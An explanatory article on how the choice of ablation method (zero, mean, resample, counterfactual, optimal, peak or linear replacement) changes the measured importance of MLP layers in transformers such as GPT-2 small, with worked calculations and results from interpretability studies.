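# How the choice of ablation changes the measured importance of MLP layers in transformers

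## What it means to measure the importance of an MLP layer

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for being the next token. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. The model computes the logits using a stack of blocks, each containing an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which many papers call a feed-forward layer.

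To find out how much an MLP layer contributes to a transformer's predictions, researchers replace the layer's output while the model runs and measure how much worse the predictions get. They call this replacement an ablation and treat the drop in prediction quality as the layer's importance. The size of the drop depends a good deal on how they replace the output, so the same layer can appear unimportant in one experiment and essential in another.

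### Inside a transformer block

A transformer keeps one vector for each token position, and every layer updates these vectors by adding something to them. The running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers interact only by reading from it and adding to it. In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers still use as a test bed, one block does this:

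x′ = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x)

x″ = x′ + m(x′)

Here x is the stream as it enters the block, h₁ to h₁₂ are the outputs of the block's 12 attention heads, and m is the MLP layer. (Each layer first rescales its input, a step known as layer normalisation, omitted here.)

Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, mixes what it reads there in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream. The MLP layer does something quite different:

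m(x) = W_O · GeLU(W_I · x)

The matrix W_I maps the stream vector to a longer vector, typically four times as long, whose entries are the layer's neurons. GeLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. W_O then maps the result back down to the width of the stream. Without GeLU, the two matrices would be equivalent to one, and the layer could only compute linear functions.

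The layer performs this calculation separately at each position. At the end of a sentence, it can use a name or number from the beginning only if an attention head has already moved that information there.

After the last block, the model normalises the stream again and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix to get the logits. Before this normalisation, the final stream is a sum, so it makes sense to ask what each term adds. In GPT-2 small, the terms are the input embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs.

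### Two test tasks and their scores

Importance always means importance for something, and two small tasks recur in this literature.

The first is indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave GPT-2 small unfinished prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". A simple procedure solves the task: collect the names, discard the one that occurs twice, output the one left over. The researchers generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by its logit difference:

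LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

The logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples, and the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the incorrect one in 99.3% of them. The softmax divides every token's exponentiated logit by the same total, so the logit difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities. A difference of 3.56 means that "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John".

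*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) favors the logit difference over other scores. Layers add to the residual stream, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of that stream, so a given contribution from one component changes the logit difference by roughly the same amount whatever the other components add. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Taking a difference also cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as a general increase in the logits of names.

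The score can mislead too. If a wrong answer starts with a high score, a change that merely breaks the model and flattens its predictions will lower that score, which looks like an improvement.

The second task is greater-than. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, prompted the same model with sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit ending above 32 is acceptable, so there is no single right token to compare with a single wrong one. They instead used the probability difference, which is the total probability on endings above YY, the last two digits of the start year, minus the total on endings up to and including YY. This ranges from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 over 10,000 prompts. A model that always answered "99" would also score well, so they added a check on sharpness, the probability of the year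 just after YY minus that of the year just before it. Sharpness was 6.0%, so the predictions do depend on the start year.

### Circuits, and the layers they leave unexplained

Researchers who study such tasks usually want to find a circuit, not only rank components. If we treat the model as a graph, with attention heads and MLP layers as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, a circuit is a part of that graph that carries out the task. Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the model can still do the task.

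For IOI, Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes by function. Some heads detect the duplicated name, some steer attention away from it, and some copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit contains no MLP layers. They left every MLP layer intact in their main experiments. They reasoned that only attention heads move information across positions, and that the task mostly requires moving the right name to the end.

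Researchers have neglected MLP layers partly because they are hard to understand. Once an attention head's attention weights are fixed, its effect on the residual stream is linear, so one can multiply its matrices with those of other heads to find their combined effect. The GeLU nonlinearity prevents this in MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues concluded that one would have to work out what individual neurons represent. They reported little success at this, except for some neurons about 5% of the way through the model that responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. Their analysis dealt with models that had no MLP layers, which they called a major weakness of the work, and they noted that these layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

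A typical circuit diagram gives attention heads names and functions but shows MLP layers as blocks with no specific function. The greater-than study is an exception. Hanna and colleagues found that MLP layers 8 to 11 (the last four, counting from 0) contributed most to the answer, along with one attention head. When they translated the outputs of layers 9 and 10 into scores over the vocabulary, they found that these layers raised the scores of only the years above YY. Attention heads bring the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLP layers do the comparison.

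Whether an MLP layer deserves a place in a circuit, or can safely stay in the background, is a question for ablation.

### Importance as a change in a score

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the importance of a component A in a model M as

Δ(M, A) = P(M with A ablated) − P(M)

where P is some measure of performance on a chosen task. They take P to be a loss, meaning a penalty for wrong predictions, so a large positive Δ marks an important component. With a score such as the logit difference the sign flips, and an important component is one whose removal produces a large drop. Δ can also come out on the other side of zero. Wang and colleagues found two heads that push against the correct name, so that disrupting them improves the score.

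Using the formula requires choosing a task and a reference for the loss. The reference can be the correct answer or, as Li and Janson prefer, the full model's own prediction. They want to know how far the ablated model departs from the original, so an ablation that happened to correct a mistake would still count as a departure. The choice with the most room for disagreement is what "with A ablated" means. Later layers take the layer's output vector as input, so one has to replace that vector rather than simply remove it.

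### Three runs of the model

One way to get a replacement is to take it from another run. Activation patching, as Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay it out, needs two prompts that call for different answers. Theirs are "The Eiffel Tower is in", the clean prompt, with the answer "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", the corrupted prompt, with the answer "Rome". The procedure has three runs:

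1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the outputs of its components.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logits.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's output, say that of MLP layer 16, with the value stored in step 1.

If the third run moves the prediction from "Rome" towards "Paris", the layer's output carried something that distinguishes the two landmarks. To put a number on it, Zhang and Nanda take the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" in each run and compute

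effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The effect is 3/6, or 0.5, because restoring this one output closed half the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value.

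One can also patch in the opposite direction by writing the corrupted value into the clean run, which measures how much of the correct behaviour breaks. This is an ablation in the sense of Li and Janson's formula, with a replacement value that comes from a prompt the experimenter chooses.

### Total effect, direct effect and single connections

Overwriting an MLP layer's output changes the residual stream that every later layer receives, so those layers may change their outputs too. The total effect includes these later changes. To measure the direct effect, an experimenter replaces only that layer's term in the sum that forms the final residual stream and keeps every other term as it was in the ordinary run.

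A two-layer example from Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, shows how the two relate. Let f₀ and f₁ be the layers. The output is

G(x) = x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x))

and f₀ occurs in it twice, once as a term of its own and once inside the input to f₁. Give each occurrence of x a separate label and there are four paths from input to output:

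G = x₀ + f₀(x₁) + f₁(x₂ + f₀(x₃))

Feeding a different input to x₁ alone changes the direct path from f₀ to the output, while feeding it to x₃ alone changes only what f₁ receives from f₀. Feeding it to both is the same as overwriting f₀ everywhere, which gives the total effect. In this small network, the total change in the output is exactly the sum of the two separate changes, which can have opposite signs. If the change in f₁'s output offsets the direct change, f₀ can have a large direct effect but a total effect near zero.

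This happens in real models, so McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) caution in *The Hydra Effect* that a ranking by total effect does not fully reflect the structure of the intact network.

Overwriting f₀ everywhere is called patching a node. Changing it along a single path is path patching, also called patching an edge when the path is one connection long. In the greater-than study, Hanna and colleagues patched the edge from MLP layer 10 to the logits. They computed the layer's output on a prompt in which the start year ended in "01" and sent that output to the logits, while the attention and MLP layers of block 11 still received the ordinary output. If the prediction shifts, layer 10's direct contribution to the logits must be responsible, because block 11's outputs have not changed.

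Node and edge patching give the same result for the last MLP layer in a model, because its output affects only the logits. Their results could differ most for the first MLP layer, because its output can affect all the later layers.

Papers differ in what they count as a "direct" effect. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to trace connections between attention heads. To measure a head's direct effect, they held all the other heads at their original values but let the MLP layers recompute. A path from a head through three MLP layers to the logits therefore counted as direct, and they attributed to the head whatever effect those layers produced from its output. Hanna and colleagues treated each MLP layer as a separate node, so the same path would appear as a chain of edges. The first convention makes it hard to see what the MLP layers contribute.

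### What the experimenter has to choose

Measuring an MLP layer's importance by ablation starts with choosing a value to replace the layer's output. Common choices are a vector of zeros, the layer's average output, its output on some other input, or a constant optimised to damage the model's performance as little as possible. These choices differ in both what they remove and what they put in its place.

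The measured importance also depends on the comparison input when the replacement or the baseline comes from a corrupted prompt. Patching between prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum can only reveal components that respond to the change of landmark. A layer that detects that the text is in English, or that the answer should be a location, produces the same output on both prompts and gets a score of zero, however much the model relies on it.

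The last choice is granularity, or how much to change at once. An experimenter can overwrite a layer at every position, a layer at one position, a single neuron, a single edge, or several layers together. For MLP layers, this choice can reverse the conclusion. When Wang and colleagues ablated the MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time, the model still did well on IOI unless the ablated layer was the first. When they ablated all the MLP layers after the first together, the model could no longer do the task.

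## Choosing the replacement value: zero, mean, resampled or optimised

Part of an MLP layer's output is usually the same on every input, and the rest changes with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation keeps the constant part and removes the rest, while resample ablation keeps the constant part and replaces the rest with the variation from another input. A small calculation shows how much the resulting importance scores can differ, even for layers that carry the same information.

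### A constant part and a varying part

Consider one number that a layer contributes to the model's output, such as the amount it adds to a particular logit. Write it as

m(x) = μ + v(x)

where μ is the average of m over the reference distribution (the set of inputs that supplies averages and replacement values) and v(x) is the deviation from that average on input x. The deviations average to zero, and σ² is their variance. Now assume a linear readout, meaning that the rest of the model just adds m(x) to its other contributions, and measure the damage as the squared change in the output, averaged over inputs. Replacing m(x) with a constant a then costs

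E[(m(x) − a)²] = (μ − a)² + σ²

Zero ablation sets the replacement value a to 0, which gives a mean squared change in the layer's output of μ² + σ², where μ and σ² are the output's mean and variance. Mean ablation sets a to μ, which gives σ². Resample ablation replaces m(x) with μ + v(x′), where x′ is an independent input and v is the deviation from the mean. The means cancel, leaving the difference between two independent deviations, so their variances add to 2σ².

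Suppose one layer outputs 11 on half of the inputs and 9 on the other half, and another outputs 1 and −1:

| Ablation | Mean 10, signal ±1 | Mean 0, signal ±1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 101 | 1 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Resample | 2 | 2 |

Both layers distinguish the same two groups of inputs, yet zero ablation makes the first look 101 times as important as the second. Resample ablation gives an average of 2 because the replacement equals the original half the time and is off by 2 the other half, giving a squared error of 4.

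Under these assumptions, resample ablation gives every layer twice the score that mean ablation does, so the ranking stays the same. Zero ablation can change the ranking. For example, it scores the layer with mean 10 and signal ±1 at 101 and a layer with mean 0 and signal ±3 at 9, while mean ablation scores them at 1 and 9. Zero ablation gives a higher score than resample ablation when the mean is larger in magnitude than the standard deviation, and a lower score when it is smaller.

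Whether 101 is the right figure depends on the question. The lost constant should count if the aim is to delete the layer's weights, since that removes the constant too, but not if the aim is to learn what the layer computes from the input, since a fixed vector could replace the constant. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) describes two kinds of pruning that correspond to these aims. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so zero ablation amounts to removing the component, and mean ablation amounts to replacing it with a bias term, a constant vector added to the stream.

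The same algebra applies to a real MLP layer, which outputs a vector at each position. If J is the matrix of the linear readout, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the layer's output, the expected squared change in the readout is ‖Jμ‖² + tr(JΣJᵀ) under zero ablation and only tr(JΣJᵀ) under mean ablation. A layer can therefore have a very large mean that adds nothing to the effect of zero ablation, provided J maps that mean to zero.

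The calculation also covers replacements that resemble the original. If the replacement's deviation from the mean has the same variance as the original's and a correlation of ρ with it, the expected squared error is 2(1 − ρ)σ². Counterfactual ablation takes its values from a prompt that shares most of the original's tokens, so ρ can be high. At ρ = 0.9 the error is 0.2σ², a fifth of the error from mean ablation. It is smaller because the ablation leaves in place the information that both prompts share. This effect is likely in the first MLP layer, which reads the stream after only one attention layer, so its output at an unchanged token may be nearly the same for both prompts.

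Without squaring, changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If mean ablation turns 11 into 10 and 9 into 10, the changes are −1 and +1, which average to zero. Li and Janson avoid this cancellation by comparing the ablated model's prediction with the full model's on each input before averaging.

### How large the constant part is

The layer's design tends to give its output a constant part. Because GeLU pushes negative numbers towards zero, a neuron whose input is symmetric around zero still has a positive average output, about 0.28 if the input follows a standard normal distribution. W_O maps these averages to a vector that is the same for every input. GPT-2's MLP layers also add a constant, learned bias vector after W_O.

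For a wide, untrained layer with random weights and standard normal neuron inputs, the output vectors for two unrelated inputs should have a cosine similarity of about 0.19, where 0 would mean no shared direction. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports a qualitatively consistent experimental result. It tracks the cosine similarity between different sequences after each block of a randomly initialised network, and finds that MLP blocks alone are enough to make the representations of different sequences more similar. Training can enlarge or shrink this shared component.

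For trained models, the quantities to compare are the mean and variance of each layer's output along the directions that later layers use. Li and Janson report loss gaps for GPT-2 small but not these quantities. The closest measurement concerns "massive activations", a few residual-stream entries far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) overwrote these entries at the layer where they first appear and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (lower is better). On the WikiText benchmark, setting them to zero gave infinite perplexity in one model and 5,729 in another, while setting them to their average values gave 5.47 and 4.88, respectively. Average accuracy on a set of question-answering tasks was about 37% in both models with zeros, and 69% and 72% with the averages.

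This is an extreme case of the left-hand column of the table above, with a huge μ and almost no σ. The entries belong to the residual stream as a whole, so the result does not give the mean of any particular MLP layer, but an MLP layer can produce them. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that zeroing the first MLP layer's output in Meta's LLaMA3 8B, only at the marker that opens every sequence, removed the massive activations. It also removed the "attention sink", the tendency of later heads to put much of their attention weight on that first position.

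At the first position, every layer's output is the same on every input, because attention looks only backwards and the opening marker is always the same token. Mean ablation and resample ablation change nothing there, while zero ablation can disable a mechanism the whole model depends on. Li and Janson leave the first position untouched when they zero-ablate, arguing that heads may read from it when no other token gives a strong signal and that it is better seen as part of the architecture. Two experimenters who both report "zero ablation of the first MLP layer" may get different results only because one of them included this position. Excluding it may not remove the problem entirely, since *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes massive activations as occurring on specific types of tokens and in very few fixed dimensions.

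For whole MLP layers, the best evidence about the constant part is indirect. García-Carrasco and colleagues pruned GPT-2 small for three tasks. Working from the last layer to the first, they ablated each component in turn and permanently deleted it if the model's predictions changed by less than a threshold. On a task of completing three-letter acronyms, they could remove about 20% of the parameters with zero ablation before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, they reached a model 66% smaller, with three attention heads and six MLP layers left, that still got 83.6% of the answers right. They attribute the difference to the fact that zero ablation tends to push later components off-distribution, which makes more components look necessary.

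On the greater-than task, mean ablation removed 82.77% of the parameters and left accuracy at 99.84%. Each MLP layer holds about 5.6% of the parameters counted, so only about three of the 12 can have survived, with constant vectors replacing the other nine. Accuracy may be a lenient measure here, though, since constants that push the model towards endings in the nineties could produce most of the correct answers.

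### Where the linear calculation breaks down

The squared-error calculation treats the rest of the model as a simple sum. Real transformers differ from this in several ways that change which ablation appears to do more damage.

Zero ablation can distort later layers' inputs through layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's input. Suppose the residual stream consists of a constant of length 10 from an MLP layer and a signal of length 1 from another component, at right angles to it. The stream has length √101, so rescaling it to length 1 shrinks the signal to about 0.1. Zero-ablating the MLP layer leaves only the signal, which then has length 1 after rescaling. Later layers therefore receive the signal about ten times as strongly, although the component that produced it hasn't changed. Mean ablation keeps the constant in place and avoids most of this effect.

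Later nonlinear layers can also make the mean a worse replacement than a resampled value. Suppose a layer outputs 1 and −1 equally often, and the next layer squares that number. The square is always 1, so the model doesn't use the difference between the two outputs. Resample ablation correctly measures no effect, since swapping 1 for −1 leaves the square unchanged. Mean ablation replaces the output with 0, a value the layer never produces, and changes the square from 1 to 0. According to Li and Janson, the mean is the best constant if the loss is squared distance and the model's output is linear in the component, with coefficients that don't vary with the component's value. Outside those conditions, they note, the mean can be an arbitrarily poor estimate.

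Mean ablation can use one average for all positions or a separate average for each. An MLP layer's typical output may differ between the second token and the fifteenth, because the residual stream carries information about position. A single average also removes these differences, which increases the ablation's measured effect by the variance of the per-position means. Separate averages avoid this but can go wrong where there is little data. Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 IOI prompts, which differ in length. At the last position of the longest prompt, the average would be that prompt's own activation, so mean ablation would change nothing there. They therefore pooled all the positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

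### Deletion and spoofing

A replacement value can do harm beyond the loss of information. Li and Janson separate two effects of ablation, deletion and spoofing. In deletion, later layers lose information about the input that they needed from the component. In spoofing, the replacement value supplies information of its own. That information may cause the model to process the prompt as if it were a different one, or it may contradict what the other components have computed and produce later activations unlike any that occurred in training.

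Their example uses two inputs, x and x′, and a model whose answer depends entirely on one component. The model outputs the probabilities (1, 0) on x and (0, 1) on x′. Without the component's information, a reasonable output would be (0.5, 0.5). The loss is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and for this output it is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead copies the component's value from x′ into the run on x, the model puts all its probability on the wrong label, and the loss is infinite.

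The example still holds when the model is slightly uncertain. If the full model gives its answer a probability of 0.999, a swapped value raises the loss by about 6.9. An independent resample swaps the value half the time, so it raises the loss by about 3.4 on average, against 0.69 for hedging. As the model's confidence rises, the increase from resampling grows without limit, while the increase from hedging stays below ln 2. In the squared-error calculation, resampling could raise the loss by at most twice as much as mean ablation. Logarithmic loss has no such limit, so a single confident layer can produce very large resample scores.

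People often describe this kind of damage as an off-distribution problem, meaning that the ablated activations don't resemble those in ordinary operation. Li and Janson argue that this description fits badly inside a network, because activations determine each other almost completely and practically any intervention creates a combination that would never occur. Some of these combinations are harmless because later layers treat the old and new values alike. Conversely, a value taken from a genuine input can spoof even when the resulting combination is ordinary, as in the two-input example.

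They also distinguish total from partial ablation. A total ablation uses a replacement that is statistically independent of the current input, as zero, mean and independent resample ablation all do. Counterfactual ablation is partial because the matched prompt depends on the original, so the replacement can still carry useful information about it. Adding random noise to an activation is also partial, because the original value is still part of the sum.

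### Optimal ablation

If deletion is the quantity of interest, the experimenter wants a total ablation with as little spoofing as possible. Li and Janson therefore replace the component with the constant that minimises the ablated model's loss:

a* = argmin over a of E[ L(M with A set to a, M) ]

Here L compares the ablated model's prediction with the full model's on the same input. They prove that no total ablation can produce a smaller loss gap. Let g(a) be the average loss when the component's value is a. Any total ablation draws its replacement from some distribution (zero and mean ablation always draw the same value). Because the draw is independent of the input, the average loss over the cases where it equals a is g(a). The method's overall loss is therefore an average of g over its draws, which cannot be lower than the minimum of g, g(a*).

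The theorem does not apply to counterfactual ablation. The sampled replacement value depends on the input, so the first step of the proof fails, and counterfactual ablation can in principle increase the loss less than optimal ablation does.

For the linear readout with squared error, g(a) = (μ − a)² + σ², which is smallest at a = μ, so optimal ablation is the same as mean ablation. A gap between the two in a real model therefore measures how badly the linear calculation fits.

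There is no known formula for a* in a transformer, so Li and Janson estimate it by starting from the mean over the task's prompts and adjusting the constant with stochastic gradient descent. In their single-component experiments, they fit a separate constant for each position up to the length of the shortest prompt, and one shared constant for all later positions. The fitted constants may not reach the minimum loss, so the reported gap could be slightly too high.

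### Six methods on the same 156 components

Li and Janson applied six ablation methods to every attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small, one component at a time, on the IOI task. For counterfactual ablation, they replaced only the names in each prompt with other random names. Counterfactual mean ablation used the average output over such altered prompts. The loss gap is the KL divergence between the ablated and the full model's predictions.

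| Method | Mean loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this method's gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

These results partly fit the linear calculation. The median shares of 33.0% and 17.7% imply that, for a typical component, resample ablation has very roughly 1.9 times the effect of mean ablation, close to the predicted factor of 2, and zero ablation has about three times the effect. But the calculation also predicts that mean and optimal ablation should agree, and for the median component optimal ablation has only a third of the effect of mean ablation. Most of the effect measured by mean ablation on this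 task therefore comes from using the mean instead of the optimal constant.

Counterfactual and optimal ablation have almost the same gap for the median component, but the mean gap is about eight times as large for counterfactual ablation, so a minority of components with very large counterfactual gaps must dominate the average. Li and Janson take the higher average as evidence of spoofing, since counterfactual ablation removes less information than optimal ablation and still does more damage. Their argument works for that minority, but not for the typical component, where the two methods hardly differ.

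The rank correlations matter most to someone who wants a list of important components. Zero ablation ranks components quite differently from counterfactual ablation, with a correlation of 0.590, while mean and resample ablation reach about 0.83. Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as the reference because they judge it the best of the earlier methods where a suitable matched prompt exists.

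Only 12 of the 156 components are MLP layers, and the paper pools them with the 144 attention heads without giving separate figures, so the medians and rank correlations describe almost only the heads. The means still put an upper bound on the MLP layers' gaps. KL divergence is never negative, so the combined gap of the 12 layers cannot exceed the total over all components. For optimal ablation that total is 156 × 0.0035, or about 0.55, so the average MLP layer's gap is at most 0.046, though a single layer's could be as high as 0.55. For zero ablation, the limit on the average is 0.76. The optimal ablation bound is low enough to show that the average MLP layer, ablated alone, matters little to GPT-2 small's predictions on IOI, but the zero ablation bound is too high to show this.

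### Objections to optimal ablation

One practical drawback of optimal ablation is that it needs a training run for each component and each task, while mean ablation needs only one pass over some data and zero ablation needs no preparation. The best constant also depends on what else the experimenter has ablated, so anyone who ablates several layers together has to fit the constants again.

A more serious concern is that the fitted constant may compensate for the missing layer as well as neutralise it. In GPT-2 small, the constant consists of 768 free numbers at each position, and the optimiser could find values that make other components behave in ways they normally don't. Li and Janson fitted the constants for attention heads within the smaller space that each head can write to. In their work on circuits, they also preferred one constant per component to one per connection, partly because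 many separate constants might add to the model's computational capacity. MLP layers have no comparable restriction, so the constant for an MLP layer may be far from any output the layer produces.

A constant replacement value contains no information about the individual prompt, so if the ablated model still predicts the right name, the remaining components must have identified it. But a constant can contain information about the task. Every prompt in the indirect object identification (IOI) task calls for a name, so a constant that raises the logits of names in general would compensate for removing a layer that recognises that a name comes next. Mean ablation can hide a layer's contribution in the same way when the average is taken only over IOI prompts, and the size of this effect depends on the reference distribution.

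A large optimal-ablation gap is strong evidence that the layer matters, because no constant can make up for its absence. A small gap shows that the model performs nearly as well with a well-chosen constant in the layer's place, but not that the layer does nothing in ordinary operation.

Training the model with dropout, which randomly zeroes components, would avoid the need to fit a replacement value. The model learns to treat zero as "no information", so zero ablation measures deletion fairly. Li and Janson reject this as a general solution because it changes the model under study. Dropout also encourages redundancy, since any component may be zeroed during training, and this makes it harder to tell what each component does.

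### Peak ablation

Another method, peak ablation, replaces a neuron's activation with a constant close to its most common value. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, suspected that a neuron stays at a default value unless it detects something. They sorted each neuron's activations into narrow bins and set the neuron to the middle of the fullest bin.

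One study compared peak ablation with zero, mean and resample ablation in three language models and an image model, ablating randomly chosen neurons in steps of 10%. With half of the neurons ablated in Mistral 7B, the share of next tokens the model predicted correctly fell from 60.05% to 51.30% with peak ablation, 49.71% with mean ablation, 48.03% with zero ablation and between 18% and 27% with resampling. This order didn't hold in every model. In the image model, the differences between peak, mean and zero ablation were within the noise. In RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in masked words, resampling from random tokens gave the lowest loss once 90% of the neurons were ablated.

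Most of these neurons have activations roughly symmetric around zero, which explains why the three constants came out so close in the right-hand column of the first table. The calculation predicts that resampling should raise the loss twice as much as mean ablation, but in Mistral it raised the loss about five times as much or more. The replacement values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, so they differed from ordinary activations in their averages as well as in their details. Li and Janson drew theirs from the same task, so the two "resample" figures aren't the same measurement.

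Pochinkov and colleagues also left MLP neurons out of their experiments. They studied values inside attention heads instead, because the MLP activation function favours positive values, which makes the neurons' distributions harder to analyse. The most common value of an MLP neuron after GeLU is probably close to zero, so peak ablation may nearly zero the neurons while leaving the layer's bias vector in place, though the experiments did not test this.

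### Replacing an MLP layer with a linear map

All the replacements so far ignore the current input or take values from another one. A different approach keeps the layer's dependence on the input but simplifies it. In the preprint *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced MLP layers with a linear function of their input, Wx + b. He fitted W and b by regression to the layer's actual outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Mean ablation is the special case in which W is zero and b is the layer's average output.

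Replacing a layer with a linear map measures how much the layer's nonlinearity contributes. In the squared-error calculation, the linear map recovers the part of σ² that a linear function of the layer's input can predict, leaving only the remainder as error. Linearising a vital layer can therefore add almost no error.

Balogh first replaced one layer at a time, with no further training. The table gives the increase in perplexity for the cheapest and the most expensive layer in each model (layers count from 0):

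| Model | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | Layer 8: 1.6% | Layer 23: 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | Layer 5: 0.38% | Layer 31: 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | Layer 5: 8.6% | Layer 2: 117.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | Layer 10: 1.9% | Layer 0: 513.2% |

In the largest Pythia model tested here, the first MLP layer is the one that a linear map cannot imitate. In GPT-2 Large, the penalty for replacing the same layer with a linear map is 1.77%. So the results don't support a general rule about first layers, and Balogh did not test GPT-2 small, the model used in most of the ablation studies. A layer that looks almost linear on average can also behave quite differently on a small share of tokens. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the linear replacement raised the loss by 0.003 on the median token but by 0.45 at the 95th percentile. Which tokens are affected depends on the context. Balogh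 listed the words that seemed to need the nonlinearity in one set of Wikipedia articles, and the list had almost no predictive value in another.

His stronger claim, that some middle layers' nonlinearity was "actively harmful", comes from experiments in which he replaced several layers and then fine-tuned the rest of the model. Linearising layers 10 to 13 of GPT-2 Medium raised perplexity by 17.9%. After 2,000 steps of training on Wikipedia text, perplexity was 10.2% below the original model's, and with further training it reached 13.5% below. But a control model that kept all its MLP layers and received the same amount of training ended 14.8% below the original, so the training explains the improvement. Only a version with learned gates, which mix the linear map with the original layer, beat the control, at 17.3% below the original. All these gains are on Wikipedia text, and on a test set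 of fiction the model with linear layers had a perplexity 38.6% above the original's.

Fine-tuning also changes what the experiment measures. Ablation holds the rest of the model fixed, so the damage reflects how the trained network uses the layer. During fine-tuning, the other layers may learn to compensate, so the final perplexity reflects how well a retrained network can do without the layer. The 17.9% rise before fine-tuning and the single-layer results in the table are the relevant measures of an MLP layer's importance in the model as it stands.

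## A test case: the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small

*Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) ranked the 24 attention and MLP layers of GPT-2 small by how much each matters when the model recalls a fact. The first MLP layer came 9th, 11th and 13th by three common methods, but 1st when the paper scored layers by swapping in their outputs from another prompt. The low ranks are surprising too, because earlier work had found that ablating this layer damages almost any task.

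### An extension of the token embedding

GPT-2 small uses the same matrix at its input and its output. At the input, the matrix supplies a vector for each token, called its embedding. At the output, the model compares the final residual stream with these same vectors to get the logits. Write e_t for the vector of token t. If the stream held only the current token's embedding, then, leaving normalisation aside, the logit for s as the next token would be

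logit(s after t) = e_s · e_t

This score is usually large when s = t, because the dot product of a vector with itself is its squared length. The model would therefore tend to predict that every token repeats. The score is also symmetric, so "York" after "New" would get the same logit as "New" after "York". Elhage and colleagues showed that a model with a shared matrix and no layers cannot fit the statistics of adjacent tokens.

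A model can avoid both problems by giving each token a second representation, which later layers can use without raising that token's own logit. The first MLP layer is well suited to produce it, because its input at each position is still mostly the embedding of the token at that position.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, call this second representation the "effective embedding". They compute it by running a token's embedding through the first MLP layer with attention ablated, so that no other token influences the result. They needed it to study an attention head in layer 10 that attends to the earlier occurrence of a token the model is about to copy and lowers that token's logit. When they represented earlier tokens by their effective embeddings, the head gave its highest attention score to the token that matched the prediction for 95.72% of the vocabulary.

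They also checked whether the model still needs the raw embedding after this layer. They subtracted it from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer had added its output, then ran the remaining layers as usual. On 3,000 documents from OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data, the average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. It should have risen if later layers relied on the raw embedding. But this is an average over about three million tokens, so increases on some tokens could have cancelled decreases on others.

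Later layers also use information that the effective embedding leaves out. In the cases where the layer-10 head helped most, McDougall and colleagues projected its input at the most-attended tokens onto those tokens' effective embeddings. The head's attention to those tokens fell by a median of 0.09, a large drop given an average of 0.21. When they instead let all the layers before the head process each token without its context, the median drop was 0.06, so the layers between the first MLP and the head also add information about the token.

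### Why ablating the layer damages almost every task

Nearly every task requires information about which tokens are in the prompt. If later layers get this information mostly from the first MLP layer, overwriting its output at every position will damage nearly every task. The raw embedding still carries each token's identity in the residual stream after the ablation, but later layers have learned to read it in a different form.

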